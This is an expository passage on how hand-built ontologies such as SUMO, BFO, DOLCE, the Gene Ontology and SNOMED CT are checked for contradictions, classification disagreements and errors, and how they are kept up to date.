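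Once Schulz and colleagues removed the axiom, they found no more contradictions and called SUMO consistent to the best of their knowledge. This is weak evidence, because the prover often ran out of time. They also found two contradictions in part of OpenCyc but none in the 146,700 statements of Mizar, a library of mathematics. Mizar is larger than SUMO, so size alone does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a computer has checked the proofs of Mizar's theorems, whereas most of SUMO's statements are axioms that people typed in.

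### A bird in an air stream

Pease and Schulz later ran a similar search on all of SUMO, including the domain ontologies. They created 45,387 subsets of it and ran Vampire on them for more than a day. Vampire found a contradiction, and the 120-step proof involved the United Nations and cyclones in the Southern Ocean.

To find the cause, they removed axioms from the proof one at a time and checked whether the contradiction remained. The United Nations turned out to be incidental, because any other collection would have done just as well. The culprit was an axiom about weather:

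airStream(a) ∧ located(x, a) → gas(x)

This says that anything located in an air stream is a gas. A bird flying through the air stream is located in it, so the bird would be a gas too. Pease and Schulz replaced "located" with "part":

airStream(a) ∧ part(x, a) → gas(x)

A bird is not part of the air stream it flies through, and the provers no longer found the contradiction.

The original axiom, as printed in the paper, also has a misspelled variable. It uses AIR for the thing in the air stream but AR for the thing that is a gas. Read literally, the axiom means that if anything is in an air stream, everything is a gas. If the error was in SUMO and not just in the paper, it would explain why the United Nations appeared in a proof about the weather.

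Pease and Schulz report that they typically find a few contradictions a year as provers improve. They compare these to bugs in software and say that people used SUMO productively while some remained undiscovered. This is reasonable, because a proof depends only on the axioms it uses. For a safety proof, people could test just those axioms, perhaps a few dozen, for consistency. That is far easier than showing that all 80,000 statements are consistent, which nobody can currently do.

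### Fitting SUMO into a prover

Most provers accept only first-order logic, which cannot directly express some of SUMO. For example, SUMO divides words into nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and particles with a single statement that has six arguments. A general rule about such divisions has to work for any number of arguments. Translators into first-order logic make a separate copy of the rule for each number up to some limit. If the limit is five, the prover cannot apply the rule to the statement about words.

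In *Adimen-SUMO*, Àlvez, Lucio and Rigau (2012) translated about 88 percent of SUMO's axioms into first-order logic. The figure must refer to the upper and middle layers, because their version leaves out the domain ontologies and has only 2,120 of SUMO's 5,595 classes. They used theorem provers to debug the translation and by 2016 had found hundreds of defects, as they report in *Evaluating Automated Theorem Provers Using Adimen-SUMO*.

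Brown and colleagues translated more of SUMO's language by turning its classes into sets. Their version handles rules with any number of arguments and rules about relations in general. They proved 23 test questions with a person guiding the computer, then divided the proofs into 4,880 smaller problems. The best automatic prover solved 77 percent of these within a minute each, but provers still could not answer most of the full questions without help.

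Pease also converted SUMO into typed first-order logic in 2023, according to Pease's publication list. In typed logic, each symbol is declared to apply to certain kinds of things, and the format Pease used supports arithmetic. The list also includes work on translating English into logic by machine.

Statements about necessity, obligation and belief are still difficult, and Brown and colleagues left them out. *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025) introduces a typed format for non-classical logics, which could eventually be used to write such statements.

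### Questions from a dictionary

An ontology can be free of contradictions and still unable to answer simple questions. To test what SUMO could answer, Álvez and colleagues generated questions from WordNet. For example, WordNet lists smoking as a kind of breathing, and both words have equivalent terms in SUMO, so one question is whether every instance of Smoking is an instance of Breathing. The prover first tries to prove that this is true, then that it is false.

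By 2019 the method had produced 16,972 questions. In *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO*, Álvez (2019) took a random sample of 169 and checked the answers and the links between WordNet and SUMO by hand.

| Result | Questions | Links correct | A link was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved the expected answer | 65 | 51 | 14 |
| Proved the opposite | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Proved neither | 87 | 51 | 36 |
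| Total | 169 | 111 | 58 |

The prover answered 82 questions, or 49 percent. In 14 cases it gave the expected answer even though the question was linked to the wrong SUMO terms. It gave the expected answer with correct links in only 51 cases, or 30 percent of the sample.

WordNet is also not always a reliable standard. It classes smoking as a kind of breathing, which some people would deny. It also classes a cloud as a physical phenomenon, which the mapping links to SUMO's natural processes. SUMO implies that no cloud is a process, presumably because it treats clouds as objects. The prover "failed" this question because of the choice Niles and Pease made in 2001.

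The 51 unanswered questions with correct links are the most informative about SUMO itself. In 45 of them, SUMO lacked the necessary axioms. In the other six, SUMO had the axioms, but the prover ran out of time.

### Contradictory, false and missing axioms

The air stream shows how these faults are related. Consider three statements:

1. Anything located in an air stream is a gas.
2. This bird is located in an air stream.
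3. No bird is a gas.

Together, the statements are contradictory, and a prover can detect this. Without statement 3, there is no contradiction, but statement 1 is still false. The prover will then derive that the bird is a gas, and no search for contradictions will reveal the mistake. A contradiction that appears when somebody adds a true statement can therefore be useful, because it can expose a false statement that was already there.

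With enough time and memory, a complete prover will find any contradiction in a set of first-order axioms, but a search that runs out of either before finding one doesn't show that the axioms are consistent. To find a false axiom that contradicts nothing else, people have to compare the model with something outside it, such as a measurement or an expert's opinion. A missing axiom shows up only when someone asks a question that depends on it and the prover can't answer. Even then, someone has to check whether the prover ran out of time.

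For a safety proof, missing axioms are usually less dangerous than false or contradictory ones, which can let the verifier prove that a dangerous system is safe. In classical logic, whatever follows from true axioms is true, however few there are, so a missing axiom can prevent the verifier from proving that a safe system is safe but cannot make it prove that a dangerous one is.

Assuming that the model is complete removes this protection. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats whatever the model doesn't state or imply as false. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) finds that almost 30 percent of SUMO's structural knowledge is missing. The assumption lets a prover answer more questions, but it can also make the prover treat a true statement as false because the model lacks it.

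Safety proofs often need an assumption of this kind. Suppose the model of the dam lists two rivers that flow into the reservoir. The verifier cannot prove that the water stays below the top of the dam, because the model allows water to arrive from elsewhere. The engineers add the axiom that no other water comes in, and the proof succeeds. If they have forgotten a stream that runs only after heavy rain, the new axiom is false, but it contradicts nothing else in the model, so a prover cannot detect the mistake.

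## 2002 to 2026: Basic Formal Ontology and whether experts apply its categories alike

SUMO has about 80,000 statements, too many for anyone to prove consistent. Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which the philosopher Barry Smith and others introduced in 2002, is small enough for such a proof. Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021), in *Basic Formal Ontology*, count only 38 categories in it. The international standard for BFO, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Top-level ontologies (TLO)* (2021), includes a section on how BFO's builders showed that its axioms don't contradict each other. But consistent axioms are not much use if people who read the same definitions put the same thing in different categories.

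### Things that last and things that happen

BFO first divides entities into things that persist (continuants) and processes that unfold over time (occurrents). Niles and Pease chose the same division for SUMO. Ana, a hospital patient, is a continuant, and her stay in hospital is an occurrent. Continuants participate in occurrents, as Ana does in her stay.

Some continuants need a bearer. Ana does not, but her height does, because it cannot move from her to someone else. A novel also needs a bearer, but any copy can serve as one. BFO's builders added a category for such copyable patterns in 2007 so that people could classify things like documents and DNA sequences.

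In *Between Heaven and Earth*, Beverley (2025) explains the differences between qualities, dispositions and roles, which are all continuants that depend on one particular bearer. A quality, such as color or mass, shows whenever it exists. A disposition may never show. Salt is soluble even if it stays dry forever, and it can lose its solubility only by changing physically. A role can also go unexercised, but its bearer can lose it without changing physically, as a student does by graduating. A function is a disposition that explains why its bearer exists, such as the heart's disposition to pump blood.

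### A patient with a fever

Suppose Ana has influenza. A builder categorizing something in her case can first ask whether it happens in stages. If it does, it is a process. If it doesn't, but it needs a bearer, the builder asks whether it always shows. If so, it is a quality. If it can lie dormant, it is a disposition when Ana would have to change physically to lose it, and a role otherwise.

| | Category | Reason |
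|---|---|---|
| Ana | object | She persists and needs no bearer. |
| Her being a patient | role | It ends when the hospital discharges her, without any physical change. |
| Her body temperature | quality | She always has one. |
| Her influenza | disposition | It can exist without symptoms, and it goes away only if her body changes. |
| Her week of fever and coughing | process | It has a beginning, a middle and an end. |

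This treatment of influenza follows the Ontology for General Medical Science, which extends BFO. In that ontology, according to *Representing Dental Caries and Dysbiosis within the Oral Microbiome*, the disease is a disposition, the disorder is the physical part of the body that has the disposition, and the disease course is the process in which the disposition manifests.

There are good reasons to classify a disease as a disposition. *The Infectious Disease Ontology in the age of COVID-19* points out that one disease can produce many different symptoms, so a definition by symptoms would not distinguish it from similar diseases. *Representing dispositions* adds that a drug can then be treated as blocking the disposition, which explains how a patient can have the disease without going through its usual course.

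The fever is harder to place, because "Ana's fever is 39 degrees" describes a quality and "Ana's fever lasted three days" describes a process. In BFO nothing can be both, so the builder has to choose one or make two entries. *Scalable representations of diseases in biomedical ontologies* found a similar ambiguity in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for medical records, where many disease terms could mean either a process or a disposition. The paper proposes a deliberately vague category for conditions, which people can split later if they need to.

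Ontologies also differ in how they define disease in general. *Development of the International Classification of Diseases Ontology (ICDO)* surveyed the definitions and found that four ontologies defined disease as a disposition, another as the outward manifestation of a disorder, and another as a pattern of abnormal functioning.

Such differences matter when people combine data. Suppose one hospital's ontology has influenza as a disposition and another's has it as a process:

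1. disposition(influenza)
2. process(influenza)
3. disposition(x) → continuant(x)
4. process(x) → occurrent(x)
5. ¬(continuant(x) ∧ occurrent(x))

The five statements are contradictory, and a theorem prover will find this quickly. The hospitals can then discuss and fix the problem. But if the second hospital's term is "flu", and nobody has added a statement that flu is influenza, there is no contradiction. A researcher who searches the combined data for illness processes longer than ten days will get only the second hospital's patients, with no warning that the others are missing.

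### A smaller aim than Cyc's

BFO's builders provide only the most general categories and leave more specific knowledge to the people who write narrower ontologies, whereas Cyc's builders wanted to supply that knowledge themselves. For example, BFO has no axiom that the dead cannot be sad, so BFO alone can't be used to infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon from the fact that Napoleon's death saddened him.

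According to ISO/IEC, the main goal of Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is to help different groups develop ontologies that are consistent with each other and do not duplicate work. Lenat had decided that the top of an ontology matters little, but BFO is meant for groups that may never meet.

The method for linking a narrow ontology to BFO goes back to Aristotle. Jansen and Smith give the pattern "An S is a G which Ds", as in "a human is an animal which is rational". Each definition names a broader category and the feature that sets the new term apart. The broader category is defined the same way, and so on up to BFO, which uses explanations and examples instead of definitions for its most general terms.

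### Do the categories have to be real?

BFO's builders hold that an ontology should describe what exists rather than the concepts in people's heads, a position they call realism. Phillip Lord and Robert Stevens, in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* (2010), point out that nobody in this debate doubts that the world is real. Realists also claim that the categories are real. To them, "cell" stands for a kind, which philosophers call a universal, that would exist even if nobody had ever thought of it. Conceptualists think that people create categories by agreeing on them.

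Smith and his colleague Werner Ceusters defended realism as a practical method. Two research groups may have different concepts, but they study the same world. If each group keeps its ontology true to what science has found, the two ontologies should stay compatible and improve as science does.

The method has some strict consequences. *Proposed actions are no actions* applies the rule that every category must have instances in the real world. A planned surgical operation may never take place, so under this rule it is not a kind of operation, and a builder has to record it as information about one.

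Gary Merrill, an ontologist at North Carolina State University, started a dispute about this in 2010. He thought Smith and Ceusters were often right about the faults of medical vocabularies, but that neither their criticisms nor their better proposals required realism. Smith and Ceusters replied that Merrill had found no errors in their work and was attacking views about universals that they did not hold. Merrill answered that the realist position was incoherent in fundamental ways.

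Merrill's first point seems right. Someone who thinks "operation" is only a useful human grouping can still keep plans and operations apart, because a planned operation may never happen.

Dumontier and Hoehndorf (2010) raised a more practical objection in *Realism for scientific ontologies*. It is often hard to show that something exists, especially if nobody can observe it directly, and scientists need clear terms for their theories in the meantime. For example, physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and didn't detect it until 2012, so for decades they needed a precise word for something that might not exist. A realist could treat the theory as a piece of information until the evidence comes in, but then the particle's place in the ontology depends on the evidence as well as on what physicists mean by the word.

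It is also hard to tell which categories are real. ISO/IEC's examples of universals include planets, vehicles, mortgage contracts and email messages. Pets, non-smokers and people with mortgages are instead "defined classes", which people put together from universals. It isn't obvious why mortgage contracts should count as a real category and people with mortgages should not.

Beverley describes a more relaxed realism. Games of chess and moral systems are human creations, but they exist whatever anyone thinks of them, so an ontology can include them. Virologists may use two different classifications of viruses, and BFO's users can represent both. Terms can also be wrong and need correcting. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Beverley holds that Pluto had never been a planet, even before the definition changed.

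A conceptualist would say that the astronomers changed what the word "planet" covers. A realist would correct a 1990 database that lists nine planets, while a conceptualist could leave it alone and note that the word meant something else at the time.

Realism helps little when a scientific theory doesn't settle how to classify the things it describes. *Challenges in Realism-Based Ontology Design*, a case study on theories of motivation in learning, notes that such theories rarely make claims at the level of BFO's categories. A psychologist can measure motivation without needing to decide whether it is a quality, a disposition or a process, but the person building the ontology has to choose one, and the psychologist's data may fit all three.

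### DOLCE and the vacant teaching post

DOLCE, a rival upper ontology from the early 2000s, describes a common-sense view of the world, drawing on language, human cognition and social practice (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023, *DOLCE*). Its builders did not try to find the categories of reality itself. Like BFO, DOLCE separates things that persist from things that unfold, but it treats roles differently. Being a patient is something that belongs to Ana in BFO, whereas DOLCE treats "patient" as a social concept that applies to Ana for a week and continues to exist after she goes home.

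The difference between BFO and DOLCE is clearest when nobody has a role. *Foundational ontologies in action* (2022) compares how seven upper ontologies treat the same short stories. In one story, Mr. Potter, who teaches class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break, and Mrs. Bumblebee replaces him after it. In BFO, a role exists only while someone has it, so there is no role of teacher of 2C during the break. In DOLCE, the role still exists but is vacant. A program that counts teaching roles during the break will therefore get different answers from the two ontologies.

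Another of the stories is about a wooden table. Borgo and colleagues, who use DOLCE, treat the table and its wood as two things in the same place. If someone demolishes the table, the table no longer exists, but the wood remains. Otte and colleagues, who use BFO, describe only one thing, a portion of wood that has the function of a table and then loses that function. A program that adds up the weights of all physical things in a room could count a 20-kilogram table twice under DOLCE, but not under BFO.

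Neither approach settles how much damage a thing can survive, which was also the problem with Cyc's bronze statue. Borgo and colleagues avoid the question in their table example by assuming that the table lasts as long as its top does.

People can even disagree while using the same ontology. DOLCE's builders let users choose whether being a table is essential to an object or just a role it plays. *Foundational ontologies in action* reports that engineers working on the same topic from the same upper ontology could produce models that contradict each other. It calls this "puzzling if not discouraging", since upper ontologies are supposed to help people combine their models.

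### Eight experts and 46 travel terms

In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying Domain Entities under Upper Ontology Classes* (2018), Stevens, Lord and colleagues measured how often this happens among experts. They invited 16 people from the list of contributors to BFO 1.1, the version in wide use at the time, and eight took part. The participants rated their own expertise at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

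The experimenters chose 46 terms for things any traveler would know, such as a tourist, a bus and an airplane flight. A short sentence showed what each term meant, for example "I like drinking a beer with my pizza" for drinking a beer. For each term, the participants picked a BFO category from a list, rated their confidence and could leave a comment. The experimenters had already agreed on a reference answer for each one.

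On average, 51 percent of the experts chose the reference answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Term | Reference answer | Experts' most common answer | Experts who chose the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | role | role | 8 of 8 |
| Airplane flight | process | process | 7 of 8 |
| To wash | function | process | 3 of 8 |
| Moment | spatiotemporal instant | temporal instant | 2 of 8 |
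| Dining | process aggregate | process | 1 of 8 |
| Clubbing | process aggregate | process | 0 of 8 |
| Vacation location | spatial region | site | 0 of 8 |

The experimenters classified clubbing as a collection of processes because each person on the dance floor dances separately, but seven of the eight experts classified it as a single process. The sentence about clubbing does not determine which answer is correct, and the experimenters could not have made it clearer without giving away their own.

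The reference answer for "vacation location" was probably wrong. In BFO, a site is a place whose position depends on the things around it, such as a bay or a hotel room, while a spatial region is a fixed part of space. One expert pointed out that the Earth moves, so places on it pass through different regions. A resort is therefore a site. For nine of the terms, no expert chose the reference answer, and for five of those the most common answer was "site".

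Comparing the experts with each other is therefore safer. On average, 69 percent of them chose the most popular answer for a term. This somewhat overstates their agreement, because even people who guess will produce a most popular answer. Fleiss' kappa is a better measure. It is 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The experts' kappa was 0.52. With this many categories, that means two experts would choose the same one a little over half the time.

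Many of the disagreements involved closely related categories. When the experimenters gave partial credit for near misses, agreement with the reference answers rose from 51 to 70 percent. But BFO's categories exclude each other, so a near miss can still cause a contradiction or incomplete search results.

The results also depend heavily on the category. Ten of the 46 terms tested five categories, such as "process aggregate", that the 2020 version of BFO no longer includes. Excluding those terms, agreement with the reference answers is about 62 percent. For the ten terms that tested the categories in Ana's case (object, role, quality, disposition and process), it is about 91 percent.

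This is encouraging for people who only need the common categories, but some of the test terms in those categories were easy to classify. The two dispositions were a "tendency" to deflate and a "tendency" to be bitten by mosquitoes, and that word made the right category almost obvious. In a patient's notes, a disposition such as "influenza" appears without that cue.

The experts were usually less confident about terms on which they disagreed. But high confidence did not always mean that they chose the reference answer. None of them chose it for "clubbing", although their average confidence was 4.25 out of 5. Familiarity with a category also helped less than the experimenters had expected. "Function" was among the most widely used categories in a large collection of biomedical ontologies, but most of the experts did not choose it for the one term where it was the reference answer.

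The study had only eight participants, though they were half of those eligible. Everyone saw the terms in the same order, with the hardest categories last, so some of the later disagreement may be due to fatigue. Lord and Stevens were also not neutral, having criticized BFO's realism years earlier. Their views could have influenced the terms and reference answers they chose, but this does not explain why eight contributors to BFO gave five different answers for "moment".

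Stevens and colleagues note that a mistake does little harm if everyone makes it in the same way. If a single team always files resorts under "spatial region", its searches will still find them. But if another team files them under "site" and the two teams combine their data, a search under one category will miss the resorts filed under the other.

### Other people and language models

A separate experiment suggests that the difficulty is not unique to BFO. In *An experimental study measuring human annotator categorization agreement on commonsense sentences*, people sorted 200 sentences into eight categories, including time, space and physical entities. They agreed on some categories but not others. In the study's interpretation, disagreement is a sign that the categories themselves may need refinement. This is a sensible way to read the BFO results too.

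Some researchers have tried using language models to assign terms to upper categories. In *Classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts using informal definitions*, Lopes, Carbonera and Abel give a model an ordinary definition of a term and have it choose the category. In *Unveiling influential factors in classifying domain entities into top-level ontology concepts*, Lopes, Carbonera and colleagues examine what affects performance on this task, using one ontology about genes and another about chemicals.

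This could save a lot of work, but a high score would need careful interpretation because the correct answers in such tests come from existing ontologies. A model scores well by making the same choices as the people who built them. If those people classified clubbing as a "process", a model that answers "process aggregate" loses a point, even though the experimenters in the BFO study would have agreed with it. A more informative test would give a model the same 46 terms and check whether it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

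### Who uses BFO

BFO has many more users than most upper ontologies, but it is hard to say how many. Otte and colleagues reported over 350 ontology projects, based on a list they consulted in December 2020. The website downes.ca quotes Wikipedia's figure of over 450 projects. Jansen and Smith report over 600 domain ontologies. Beverley reports over 700 "open-source ontology initiatives", and the National Center for Ontological Research reports over 700 research projects in *Basic Formal Ontology*.

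The growth is probably real, but the figures are not all counts of the same thing. Otte and colleagues refer to a list on BFO's website, as do Jansen and Smith. The current version, BFO's *Users*, includes a retired medical vocabulary, a software tool and a benchmark for language models, and it lists an ontology of self-driving cars twice. An entry on the list also doesn't show how much of BFO a project uses. Stevens and colleagues looked at the OBO Foundry, a collection of biomedical ontologies that recommends BFO. The most widely used category they tested, "quality", appeared in only 28 percent of the ontologies they could analyze.

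Government agencies have also adopted BFO. According to Jansen and Smith, a joint standards committee of the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies has mandated its use, and the Department of Homeland Security has built its agency-wide data repository around BFO. Beverley dates the committee's decision to 2024 and describes it as an endorsement of "baseline standards". The decision also covered the Common Core Ontologies, eleven ontologies that add more specific terms, such as "agent", below BFO's. Beverley and Smith both help run the National Center for Ontological Research, so Beverley is not neutral about BFO either.

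A mandate gives agencies a good reason to use BFO whether or not its categories are the best ones, because separate offices can benefit from sharing one set of categories. Stevens and colleagues regard many claims about the benefits of upper ontologies as assertion, though they cite some evidence that such ontologies make models more consistent.

The ISO/IEC standard isn't evidence that BFO's categories are the true ones either, because it also includes an ontology that conflicts with BFO. BFO became part 2 of the standard in November 2021. *Foundational ontologies in action* lists DOLCE as part 3 and a third upper ontology, TUpper, as part 4. DOLCE treats a table and its wood as two things, while BFO's builders describe them as one.

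Adoption also does not show that models built on BFO make good predictions. BFO's axioms imply that the course of Ana's influenza takes time and that something material participates in it, but not how long it will last or whether she will recover. A model can therefore conform to BFO even if it is badly wrong about how long influenza lasts.

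## 2000 to 2026: what it takes to keep a working ontology correct

The Gene Ontology and the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, two ontologies full of specific knowledge, are the best evidence that hand-built models can succeed. Biologists and hospitals use them every day, and both have lasted more than twenty years. Both need constant correction, and some serious errors in SNOMED CT concerned conditions as common as heart attacks.

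### What genes do

The Gene Ontology, which its founders described in a 2000 paper, is a list of terms for what genes do. Curators read scientific papers and link genes to these terms. Each link, called an annotation, includes the kind of evidence behind it. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the curators had made 1,135,364 annotations supported by experiments, drawing on more than 185,000 papers.

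Suppose a biologist finds 200 genes that are unusually active in a tumor and wants to know what they have in common. If 400 of about 20,000 human genes have annotations for DNA repair, about four of them would be among the 200 by chance. If the biologist finds 20, DNA repair probably has something to do with the tumor. The count includes genes annotated with a specific kind of DNA repair, because every kind comes under the general term.

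The US National Institutes of Health has long paid for the central project. Many of the curators work for separate databases about particular species, such as PomBase for fission yeast. The 2025 paper has more than 130 authors, a rough guide to how many people are involved but not to how many work on it full time.

The project publishes several releases a year. The table compares the release of July 2025 with that of November 2022.

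| | Terms in July 2025 | Added | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological processes, such as DNA replication | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 |
| Molecular functions, such as binding to DNA | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 |
| Places in the cell | 4,052 | 103 | 90 |
| Total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 |

That is about 280 new terms and 1,500 retired ones a year. For a long time the ontology grew from the bottom up, as curators asked for a new term whenever a paper described something they couldn't find in the list. In the past five years the maintainers have put more effort into reviewing it from the top down and removing redundant or imprecise terms. Users had often complained that their analyses returned long lists of nearly identical terms.

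The annotations need upkeep too. Curators add about 4,000 a month from new publications, according to *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling*, and they revise or remove some old ones when new experiments supersede them.

Retiring a term can take a lot of work. Histones are proteins that DNA wraps around, and cells attach chemical tags to them. The old term "methylated histone binding" meant only that a protein attaches to a histone with a certain tag. The maintainers replaced this and similar terms with separate ones for proteins that add, recognize or remove tags. Curators then had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand, because the old annotations did not record what each protein does to the histone.

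Curators also combine annotations into causal models, which are closer to a world model than a list of terms is. These models describe how the activity of one gene's product affects the next, and there were 1,571 of them in July 2025. When PomBase joined its models together, it found genes that yeast can live without in the middle of pathways that yeast apparently needs. If such a pathway is a single chain, removing any gene in it should kill the cell. The cell survives, so the models may be missing a second route.

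### What patients have

SNOMED CT supplies codes for patient records. If a hospital records a heart attack under one code, a researcher who searches for heart disease should find that patient, along with everyone else whose code comes under heart disease. SNOMED CT descends from a vocabulary that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965, and it first appeared under its present name in 2002. Health care providers in more than fifty countries use it, according to *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy of SNOMED CT*.

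In November 2022, SNOMED CT had 358,723 active concepts, connected by 576,439 "is a" links and 639,483 links of other kinds. SNOMED International, a nonprofit funded largely by fees from member countries, maintains it and releases a new international edition every month. The National Library of Medicine, which distributes SNOMED CT in the United States, lists October 30, 2026 as the release date of the November edition. Countries can add their own concepts, and the library's *Changes in the March 2026 US Edition release* (2026) reports 114 new American ones.

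Much of the upkeep is mundane. For *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), SNOMED International added the British spelling "sulphate" to 429 concepts. It also retired 11 concepts for patients waiting for a procedure, because it considers such administrative matters out of scope. Changes also come from partner organizations and users, who can submit requests, according to *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026).

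Retired codes remain in old patient records. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* reports that some of these codes have no current equivalent, often because their meaning was ambiguous. Anyone who studies twenty years of records therefore has to decide what a doctor meant by a retired code.

### Arteries of the foot in the abdomen

The best-known audit of SNOMED CT started with two practical projects that needed its categories. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) checked the categories above a set of codes for common medical problems. They found diabetes among the diseases of the abdomen and the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. They also found that myocardial infarction (heart attack) was missing from ischemic heart disease, the category for heart disease caused by a shortage of blood. They concluded that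 their projects could not use the categories without significant changes.

The trouble with arteries comes from the way SNOMED CT handles body parts. A disease of a part is usually a disease of the whole, so inflammation of the heart muscle is a kind of heart inflammation. But amputating a finger is not a kind of hand amputation. SNOMED CT's builders separate these cases by making three categories for each body part, as Seyed, Rector and colleagues explain in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*. For the heart, these are "entire heart", "part of heart" and "heart structure", which covers the other two.

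Heart muscle is classified under "part of heart" and therefore under "heart structure". The builders define carditis as inflammation in a heart structure, so inflammation of the heart muscle counts as carditis. They define pancarditis, inflammation of the whole heart, using "entire heart", so inflammation of the muscle alone does not count as pancarditis. The method works only if builders choose the right category every time. If they define hand amputation using "hand structure" instead of "entire hand", the program will infer that amputating a finger is a hand amputation.

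Arteries add another complication, because they branch. The arteries of the foot are distant branches of an artery that runs through the abdomen. Here is a simplified set of axioms that produces the mistake:

| | In English | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blocked foot artery is a disease located in a foot artery. | located(BlockedFootArtery, FootArteryStructure) |
| 2 | Foot arteries come under the abdominal artery they branch from. | kindOf(FootArteryStructure, AbdominalArteryStructure) |
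| 3 | Abdominal arteries come under the abdomen. | kindOf(AbdominalArteryStructure, AbdomenStructure) |
| 4 | A disease located in a structure is also located in any wider structure above it. | located(d, p) ∧ kindOf(p, q) → located(d, q) |
| 5 | A disease located in the abdomen is an abdominal disease. | located(d, AbdomenStructure) → abdominalDisease(d) |

Statements 1, 2 and 4 imply that the blockage is in an abdominal artery. The program then uses statement 3 to infer that it is in the abdomen, and statement 5 to derive abdominalDisease(BlockedFootArtery). A researcher who searches for patients with abdominal disease will then get people with a blocked foot artery. The doctor who entered the code did nothing wrong and would have no reason to notice the error.

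Statement 2 is the false one, since it treats a branch as a part. SNOMED CT's builders remove logical conflicts before each release, but this error did not cause one, because the logic they used had no way to state that the foot and the abdomen have no parts in common.

SNOMED International's editorial rules now address at least two of the faults. *Cardiovascular System* specifies that "artery", in the context of an injury or an operation, means a single tube without its branches, so nobody should write statement 2. *Ischemia*, a training page based on the January 2026 rules, includes myocardial infarction in ischemic heart disease. The system of three categories per body part is still in use, according to *Anatomical Concept Model*.

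Most of the errors Rector and colleagues found were systematic, so correcting one cause would repair many categories. Their audit took less than three person-months. They estimated that a small team with good tools could thoroughly check the set of common problems in under two years.

Finding people to do this was harder. An anonymous commenter on a blog that reprinted the paper's conclusions pointed out that the heart attack problem was already in SNOMED CT's issue tracker. Another commenter guessed that only about ten people in the world had the expertise to fix such problems properly, and added that the user community had to agree on each correction.

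Other audits found errors too. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, compared SNOMED CT with DOLCE's categories and found places where SNOMED CT's builders had confused "part of" with "kind of". In *Scalable quality assurance for large SNOMED CT hierarchies*, three experts reviewed 300 concepts about bleeding and agreed that 87 had errors. The auditors were testing a way to find groups of concepts with more errors than usual, so this 29 percent is not an error rate for all of SNOMED CT.

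Such errors can affect much research. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy on cohort queries* notes that the world's largest network for observational health data has adopted SNOMED CT as its standard for diagnoses.

### How one change spreads

A general category takes a lot of work to change because the change affects everything below it. In earlier versions of the Gene Ontology, "metabolic process" could cover any chemical conversion in a cell. The maintainers have begun to restrict it to pathways that build molecules or break them down, and to treat single conversions as molecular functions.

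One term the maintainers retired was "DNA methylation on cytosine", which means attaching a chemical tag to one of the four letters of DNA. They retired it because it described a single chemical conversion and so duplicated an existing molecular function. Curators moved many of its genes to a term for the process in which methylation helps pack DNA tightly. The experiments behind those annotations had not changed, but an analysis using the new release can give a different result. Aleksander and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which release they used.

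In SNOMED CT, a change to one concept can also lead to changes in concepts that are not its subtypes. *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* announces a revision of "neuroendocrine neoplasm", a general category of tumors, to follow a new edition of the World Health Organization's classification. The revision covers the category's subtypes and related concepts elsewhere, including diagnoses and procedures.

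A program can work out what follows from a change within one ontology, but people have to pass the change on to other ontologies. The OBO Foundry, the collection of biomedical ontologies that recommends BFO, tries to make this easier with a rule that only one ontology should define each term. Everyone else should refer to that definition by its identifier.

Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen tested how well 53 candidate ontologies followed the rule in *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?* (2011). In September 2010, only 16 referred to a term from another ontology, and 51 had at least one term that shared its name with a term in another ontology without a reference between the two. Some references were broken because they used an identifier prefix that the source ontology had since abandoned. BFO's identifiers had several prefixes, which other builders used inconsistently.

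Three ontologies, on units of measurement, qualities and mass spectrometry, contained their own versions of BFO terms. Copying a term like this saves trouble until someone revises the original. BFO's 2020 version, for example, no longer includes "process aggregate". A reference to that category would break and somebody would probably notice, but a copy would keep working with the old meaning, without warning.

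Only about 3 percent of the terms overlapped, and some of those were not duplicates. For example, the ontologies of frog and zebrafish anatomy share many names, but use them for different animals' body parts, such as the heart. Ghazvinian and colleagues still thought that eliminating the overlap would be exceptionally difficult, if not impossible.

### Why these two lasted

The maintainers of both projects keep their subjects narrow. The Gene Ontology's maintainers have retired terms for reactions that don't matter in living cells, just as SNOMED International retired the concepts about waiting for a procedure. But a narrow subject doesn't guarantee that an ontology will last. Cycorp's Terrorism Knowledge Base had one and lasted only four years.

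They have also had steady funding. New papers and new disease classifications keep appearing, so neither could probably stay accurate without that funding. But Cyc also had funding for almost four decades, and outsiders never came to rely on it in the same way.

Cyc had fewer people outside the company who could find its mistakes. The Gene Ontology's users complained about near-duplicate terms, and its maintainers acted on the complaints. But users mostly find faults in the parts they use. Doctors choose a code and rarely look at the categories several levels above it, whereas software follows those categories literally. SNOMED CT was nine years old when Rector and colleagues reported that heart attacks were missing from its category for ischemic heart disease. They found the error because they were trying to use the upper levels.

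Fourth, both use simple logic. Most of their statements just link one term to another, as in "this is a kind of that" or "this disease is located in that body part". A program can derive every consequence of statements in SNOMED CT's logic in a reasonable time, which is impossible in general for the richer languages of Cyc and SUMO. Curators can therefore recompute all the categories after a change and look at the result. When Seyed and colleagues tried other ways of representing body parts, the slowest in preliminary tests was one that added "or" to the definitions while keeping the three categories.

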